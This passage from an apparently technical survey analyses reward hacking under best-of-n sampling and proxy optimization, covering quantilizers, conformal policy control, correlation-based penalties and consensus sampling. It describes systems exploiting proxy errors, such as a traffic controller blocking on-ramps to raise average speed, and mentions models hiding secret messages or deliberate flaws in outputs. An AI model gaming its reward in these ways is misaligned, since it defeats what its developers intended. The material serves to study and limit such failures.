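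Light-tailed errors give little protection if they depend on true value. Suppose true value has a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact for actions whose true value is more than 1 from the average, and for the rest it has a normal error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The proxy is therefore unbiased at every level of true value. But extremely high scores come almost entirely from mediocre actions with large positive errors, and the average true value of the actions that pass a score threshold falls back to zero as the threshold rises. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the formal study of Goodhart's law to errors that depend on true value.

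### When more drafts make best-of-n worse

Even when the reward has a heavy tail, best-of-n can't make it enormous at almost no divergence from the base model, because it makes no output more than n times as likely as the base model does. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the chance of a reward above x falls like e^(−x^θ), the expected reward of best-of-n grows at most like (log n)^(1/θ). Going from 10 drafts to 10,000 quadruples log n, so this limit doubles for a normal-like tail (θ = 2) and grows 16-fold for a heavy tail (θ = 0.5). True value can still rise and then fall as n grows.

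Whether it does depends on how good the top-scoring answers really are. Rank the base model's answers by proxy score from 0 to 1, and let Q(u) be the average true value at rank u. The average true value of best-of-n is then

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that the graph of V(n) has no more turns than the graph of Q. If Q never falls, extra drafts never lower V(n). If Q rises and then falls, V(n) has at most one peak.

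Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the peak the hacking threshold. They find it by solving

∫₀¹ Q(u)(1 + n log u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

They say that V(n) has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward. This is too broad, because V(n) can have several turning points when the curve Q does. The equation is still correct when Q has a single peak.

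For instance, let true value equal rank, except that the very top answers are worthless:

| Drafts n | Top 1% worthless | Top 0.01% worthless |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 0.37 |

If a fraction δ of answers is worthless, the peak is at about 1/√δ drafts, which is 10 in one column and 100 in the other. A developer who tested up to 100 drafts would see steady improvement in the second column and might wrongly expect it to continue. Gui and colleagues show that a defect in the top δ of answers can change V(n) by at most nδ times the range of true value, so testing with a small n can't rule out a rare defect.

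They also work out how different errors affect Q when true value is bounded. Best-of-n approaches the highest possible true value when the errors are independent and normal. It levels off below that when the errors have exponential tails on both sides, and returns to the base model's average when they are heavy-tailed. It can do worse than picking an answer at random if the errors are normal but vary most for the worst answers.

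### Right answers against wrong ones

The spread of errors also matters for problems with right and wrong answers. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, suppose that the scores of right answers have a normal distribution with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and those of wrong answers have mean μ₂ and standard deviation σ₂. The highest of n normal scores is roughly the mean plus √(2 log n) standard deviations. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at about

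n = exp((μ₁ − μ₂)²/(2(σ₂ − σ₁)²)).

This is only a rough guide to where accuracy peaks, and it is very sensitive to the spread of the scores. If right answers score 1 point higher on average and their scores have a standard deviation of 1, wrong answers catch up after about 270,000 drafts when the standard deviation of their scores is 1.2, after about 260 when it is 1.3, and after about 7 when it is 1.5.

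Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. Right answers had higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. In many cases, therefore, picking the highest-scoring answer might eventually give worse results as more answers are generated.

Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, with 32 answers per prompt, and found few such failures, all in code generation. The two findings are compatible, because 32 answers may be far too few for wrong ones to score as high as right ones. In a separate test with up to 256 answers per maths problem, one reward model failed clearly when it was given the answers without the questions. Accuracy peaked at 4 answers and had fallen by 6 percentage points at 256. When the model was also given the questions, accuracy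 peaked at 64 answers, with no statistically clear fall afterwards.

### How regret grows with the proxy's error

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a bound that doesn't require knowing the shape of the error. Let ε² be the proxy's average squared error under the base model. Let C be the average density ratio of some better policy that best-of-n is trying to match, and let true value range from 0 to 1. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, the regret, or shortfall against the better policy, is at most

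C/n + ε√n.

More drafts reduce C/n because they make it more likely that at least one draft is as good as the better policy's answers. The term ε√n, which grows with n, comes from the density-ratio bound, which limits the average squared error under best-of-n to nε². The average size of the error is therefore at most ε√n.

With C = 16 and ε = 0.01, the bound is:

| Drafts n | C/n | ε√n | Regret, at most |
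|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 200 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Huang and colleagues also prove that in some cases the regret does grow in proportion to ε√n, up to logarithmic factors. Even with the best n, the worst-case regret of best-of-n shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3) as the proxy improves. No method can guarantee a regret below a quarter of ε√C, which is 0.01 in this example.

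Their own method reaches this limit up to a constant factor. It uses a chi-squared penalty, under which an action's density ratio rises linearly with its score instead of exponentially. The method's guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows, because the penalty's strength and the number of drafts are set separately. In the example, it needs roughly 400 drafts, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

Jain, Bhattad and Ray Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, reach the same limit for normal errors by adding random noise to the scores before choosing the highest-scoring draft. This method is equivalent to the softened best-of-n that Aminian and colleagues studied. But with the best noise level for this example, the proof requires roughly e⁴⁰⁰ drafts, so it doesn't guarantee good results at any practical n.

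To choose the right penalty or noise level, a developer needs estimates of C and ε. A small ε is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the proxy is exact except that it overrates a one-in-a-million catastrophe by 1, ε is only 0.001. With 10,000 drafts, the squared-error bound then limits the expected error to 0.1, while the simpler bound nk limits it to 0.01. The squared-error bound is tighter when moderate errors are spread over many answers. If the proxy overrates every answer by 0.01, the squared-error bound at 10,000 drafts is 1 and the simpler bound is 100.

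## Using evidence about harm instead of the worst case

The quantilizer bound is the best possible for a designer who knows only the average hidden harm of the base distribution. A designer who knows more can often do better. In the delivery example, that average is 0.2 and the best guaranteed true value is 7.60. If the firm found that all the hidden harm came from running red lights, its drivers could speed on every trip and get a true value of 10.

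Hidden harm is hidden only from the proxy. People can often see it afterwards, for instance when a driver reports a collision.

### Choosing the ratio limit from records

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use such records to decide how far a new system may move from a safe policy. The developer has a safe policy γ, an optimized policy μ that nobody has tested, and a tolerance t for the average harm per action. With one round of records, the method works like this:

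1. Run the safe policy and record each action and its harm, on a scale from 0 to B.
2. Pick a trial ratio limit b and cap the optimized policy, so that the probability of action a is proportional to the smaller of μ(a) and bγ(a).
3. Give each recorded action i a weight wᵢ equal to its density ratio under the capped policy. An action that the capped policy takes five times as often counts five times.
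4. Estimate the capped policy's risk as (Σ wᵢcᵢ + wB)/(Σ wᵢ + w), where cᵢ is the recorded harm and w is the largest weight any action could have. The extra terms treat the next action as if it will do the worst possible harm.
5. Start with a b so small that the capped policy is just the safe one. Raise b until the estimate exceeds t, and keep the last value that passed.
6. To act, draw an action from the optimized policy and accept it with probability bγ(a)/μ(a), or always if that is more than 1. After a rejection, draw again.

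If a developer estimated the risk of many policies from the records and chose the most ambitious one that looked safe, they would tend to choose one whose risk was underestimated. The allowance for the next action and the cautious search order reduce this bias.

Suppose the delivery firm has records of 1,000 trips in exactly the base proportions, with five collisions. Its optimized policy runs red lights on 60% of trips, speeds on 25%, carries one order on 10%, takes back streets on 4% and takes the main road on 1%. The estimated risk depends on where the collisions happened:

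| Ratio limit b | Largest density ratio | Expected proxy score | Worst-case risk | Three collisions at red lights, two while speeding | All five on the main road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe policy | 1 | 4.22 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 5 | 7.70 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 12.5 | 9.05 | 6.3% | 7.4% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 33.3 | 9.87 | 16.7% | 14.9% | 3.2% |
| No limit | 60 | 10.72 | 30% | 23.8% | 5.7% |

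(The largest density ratio exceeds b because the capped probabilities must be scaled up to total 1.)

With a tolerance of 10%, a firm that relies on the worst case can use b = 5 but not b = 20. The collision records help only if the harm happened somewhere other than where the adversary would put it. If the collisions happened on the main road, the firm can use the optimized policy without any limit. If they happened on the fast trips, the records don't justify a larger b than the worst case does.

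### What the guarantee assumes

Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected harm of the next action is at most

t + max(t, B − t) × ε.

Here ε is the average relative change in the chosen ratio limit if one record were different. With B = 1, a tolerance of 5% and an ε of 0.01, the guarantee is just under 6%.

The theorem assumes that harm has a known maximum, that the safe policy meets the tolerance, and that the safe and optimized policies can take the same actions. Someone must also be able to observe the harm, and the situations the system faces must keep coming from the same distribution. The guarantee holds on average over those situations, so a medical system could meet its tolerance overall and still do badly with an unusual group of patients. The exact weights are impractical to compute over many rounds, so the experiments used approximations.

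In one experiment, a system chose which data to learn from in three datasets where some data was off limits. The method kept violations at the 20% tolerance while prediction error fell. In another, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial problem modelled on protein design. Without a limit, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules. With tolerances above 60%, fewer proposals broke the rules and the model found slightly better sequences, probably because it wasted fewer tests. In a third experiment, the method stayed below a 40% tolerance and earned rewards at least comparable to those of a standard method.

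These results are encouraging for frequent, mild failures, where limiting the system can even help it, but a 20% chance of a catastrophe would be unacceptable.

### Why n records can't certify a risk far below 1/n

Even if no record shows any harm, the estimated risk still includes the allowance for the next action. The weights of n records add up to about n, so if the largest density ratio is D and B is 1, the estimated risk is about D/(n + D). Certifying a risk of one in a million therefore takes 999,999 clean records for plain imitation, where D is 1, and about 20 million for a system where D is 20.

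A cleverer method couldn't improve on this much. Suppose people cause some harm with probability p, and the new system makes it D times as likely. People produce n clean records with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A developer who deploys the system whenever the records are clean therefore faces an expected harm of at least

Dp(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 1/n, this is about 0.37D/n. A guarantee based only on the records can't be lower, because the developer can't rule out that p is 1/n. If D is 20, certifying a bound of one in a million takes at least 7.4 million clean records.

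In the difficult-task example, people cause one catastrophe in a million attempts. A designer who knows that rate can keep a system that always succeeds at the task to at most one catastrophe in 50,000 attempts. A designer who has only records of people's attempts can certify the same limit with conformal policy control, but this takes about a million attempts without a catastrophe, and people have only a 37% chance of making that many without one. The records would also omit any catastrophe that left nobody to record it.

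The stability term ε makes this harder still. An ε of 0.01 adds about one percentage point to the guarantee, even when the tolerance is one in a million.

Milder events can help if the designer knows how they relate to the catastrophe. If at most 1 near miss in 1,000 turns into a serious crash, then certifying a near-miss rate of 1 in 1,000 also certifies a crash rate of 1 in a million. At a ratio of 20, certifying that crash rate this way takes about 20,000 clean records instead of 20 million. But the link between near misses and crashes must also hold for the new system, and records of the old one can't establish that.

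### Harm that nobody can observe directly

Sometimes even complete records don't show whom a treatment harmed, because a patient who does badly after it might have done just as badly without it. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) addresses this problem for outcomes that are either good or bad. Its method uses data from a randomized trial to limit the probability of treating a person who would have done better untreated. The guarantee holds for a finite number of records, even if the model that predicts outcomes is wrong.

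A trial can limit how common harm could be, because harm requires a bad outcome with treatment and a good outcome without it, and the trial shows how common each of these is. Suppose 80% of a group do well with treatment and 70% do well without it. The treatment might harm nobody, or it might harm up to 20%. If nothing distinguishes the people in the group, a policy with a 5% tolerance for harm can treat only a quarter of them, although treating everyone would improve the average outcome.

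An agent can also use a model of its environment to predict harm instead of experiencing it directly. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) study an agent that has a safe fallback policy and a model with reliable error margins. Before each action, the agent makes a pessimistic forecast of the harm that would follow if it took the action and then switched to the fallback. If this forecast plus the harm so far exceeds its safety budget, the agent switches to the fallback immediately. With high probability, it stays within budget in every episode.

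This agent doesn't have to stay near the fallback policy, and as its model improves, its performance approaches the best that the budget allows. But it needs a lot of knowledge: a measure of harm, known limits on how abruptly the environment can change, and error margins that contain the true values.

### A known correlation between proxy and true value

A designer may instead know how well the proxy tracks true value in ordinary use. Laidlaw and colleagues assume the two have a positive correlation r over the states and actions the base policy visits. In their traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true objective was to shorten commutes. These were correlated under ordinary driving, but when a system maximized average speed, its cars blocked the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move freely.

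Let σ_U and σ_V be the standard deviations of the proxy and of true value under the base policy, and let χ² be the chi-squared divergence between the new policy's visits and the base policy's. The theorem is

(gain in true value)/σ_V ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in proxy)/σ_U − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

To see why, we can measure both quantities in standard deviations from their averages. The proxy is then r times the true value plus a leftover part that has variance 1 − r² and is uncorrelated with the true value. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy with divergence χ² can raise the average of the leftover part by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Any further gain in the proxy must come from an increase in the true value.

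For a quantilizer that makes a single decision, χ² is 1/q − 1. If proxy scores are normally distributed, the theorem guarantees these changes in true value, in standard deviations:

| q | Gain in proxy | r = 0.8 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 1.13 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | −0.06 | 0.50 | 1.35 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | −4.1 | −1.9 | 1.27 |
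| 0.001 | 3.37 | −19.5 | −11.6 | −1.10 |

Even a correlation of 0.9 justifies only mild selection, though the actual result may be much better. If the proxy and true value were jointly normal, a quantilizer with r = 0.9 and q = 0.01 would gain 2.4 standard deviations, but the designer could rely on that gain only if they knew the distribution was jointly normal.

The theorem suggests subtracting σ_U√(1 − r²) × √χ² from the proxy during training. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee an improvement over the base policy in general, though it can guarantee that the system does no worse. At the best penalty strength for each task, which a developer who can't measure true reward might not find, the results were:

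| True reward | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Blood glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Trained on the proxy, chi-squared penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |
| **Share of possible improvement achieved** | **84%** | **11%** | **86%** |

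The penalty therefore prevented little of the possible improvement in two tasks but most of it in the pandemic task, where the proxy left out the political downsides of some decisions.

Rare catastrophes undermine this approach too, because the correlation has to include them. Suppose the proxy equals the true value except in a one-in-a-million disaster, unrelated to the proxy score, that lowers the true value by a million of the proxy's standard deviations. The true correlation is about 0.001, but the correlation in 10,000 records would almost certainly be 1.

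### Several models, some of them safe

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) supposes that a developer has several models and knows that at least s of them are safe, but not which ones. The algorithm picks a model at random, draws an answer from it and computes each model's probability of giving that answer. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all of them. After R rejections, it abstains.

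For instance, with three models and s = 2, the algorithm always accepts an answer if all three models give it the same probability. If one model gives an answer a probability of 0.5 and the others give it one in a million, the algorithm accepts it about 6 times in a million. This rule can catch a harm that nobody could find by reading the answer, such as a secret message or a deliberate flaw in a long program.

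The probability of a harmful answer is at most R times its average probability under the s safest models. In any one round, the chance of producing a given answer is the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to it, which can't exceed its average probability under the s safest models. There are at most R rounds, so the total chance is at most R times that average. This is the same bound as for best-of-n, with the safest models as the base distribution, and it holds even though the developer can't identify them.

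The algorithm limits harm by sometimes abstaining, which makes it less useful. If two of three models are safe and their distributions overlap by 0.2, it abstains with a probability of at most 0.9ᴿ. This bound is 35% for R = 10 and about 1% for R = 44, but with R = 44 the limit on harm is 44 times the safe models' average. Overlap can shrink exponentially as a text gets longer, so the algorithm suits short or tightly specified answers better than essays.

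Kalai and colleagues tested the algorithm on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which produced images containing a hidden, fictitious credit card number. Picking a source at random would give an unsafe image a third of the time. The algorithm never returned one, and its abstention rate fell from 37% at R = 1 to zero at R = 4. This was an easy test, because the two safe sources were the same model and so overlapped completely.

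This method gives up originality. The algorithm can't distinguish a good answer that only one model could find from a harmful answer that only one model would produce, so it rejects both. The models must also fail in different ways. If the same trick makes most of them misbehave, they will agree on a harmful answer.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that never abstains. After R rejections, it returns one of the rejected answers. Its stated limit on harm is the number of models times the safe models' average harm, plus a term that the proof treats as negligible. But if the algorithm accepts only 10% of answers per round and R is 3, it returns a rejected answer 73% of the time. Kalai and colleagues' analysis implies that when agreement is this low, no method that always answers can guarantee harm below 10 times the safe average. With three models, the first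 term is only 3 times that average, so the extra term can't be negligible.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Best-of-n often fails because the reward model overrates answers unlike those it learned from. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) lower the scores of such answers. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network's error is larger on unfamiliar answers, so they subtract a multiple of that error from each answer's score and choose the answer with the highest result.

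The theorem covers a simple setting in which answers are normally distributed vectors, rewards are linear, and the reward model is wrong only about features that the true reward ignores. If those features add as much spread to the scores as the features that affect the true reward, ordinary best-of-n gets only 71% of the true reward that a perfect judge would get from the same answers, however many there are. The cautious version's share approaches 100% as the number of answers grows. But ordinary best-of-n never gets worse with more answers in this setting, so the theorem doesn't explain the declines that the cautious version is meant to prevent.

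The experiments did show such declines. A language model with 3 billion parameters wrote up to 512 answers to each problem, and the researchers trained the familiarity network only on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Accuracy with 512 drafts was:

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 (harder maths) | BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
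| Familiarity alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

Adding the reward to familiarity improved results on GSM8K by less than a percentage point and made them worse on the harder sets. Some of the benefit may come from format, since one high-scoring wrong answer in the paper was long and ignored the required layout, while a correct one was short and followed it.

A correct answer reached by an unusual method looks unfamiliar too, so the penalty can discard the kind of answer someone might want a more capable system to find. The penalty also does not stop a harmful answer that looks ordinary.

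Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, instead judge a system by its win rate, which is how often people would prefer its answer to another one. They give a variant of best-of-n that provably eliminates reward hacking by this measure while remaining statistically optimal. Win rate suits reward models, which developers usually train on comparisons, but it ignores how bad a losing answer is, so a catastrophic answer that appears once in a million times can lower the win rate by at most one in a million.
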